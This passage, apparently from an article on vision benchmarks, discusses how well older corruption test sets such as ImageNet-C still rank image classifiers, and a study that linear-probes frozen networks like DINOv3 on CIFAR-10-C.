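Old test sets are also still largely useful for ranking models. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66 between ImageNet-C and LAION-C across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Ignoring ties, this means the two test sets order about 83% of model pairs the same way. For a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-C is as large a shift as it was in 2019. It remains a sound way to compare architectures or training methods on that dataset, provided the training augmentations don't imitate the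 test's corruptions.

Many current networks fall between these cases. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) examines networks such as DINOv3 by freezing their weights and fitting a simple classifier to their features. The classifier is trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, then tested on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. The network's pretraining data may have included such corruptions, but readers can judge this only if those data are public.
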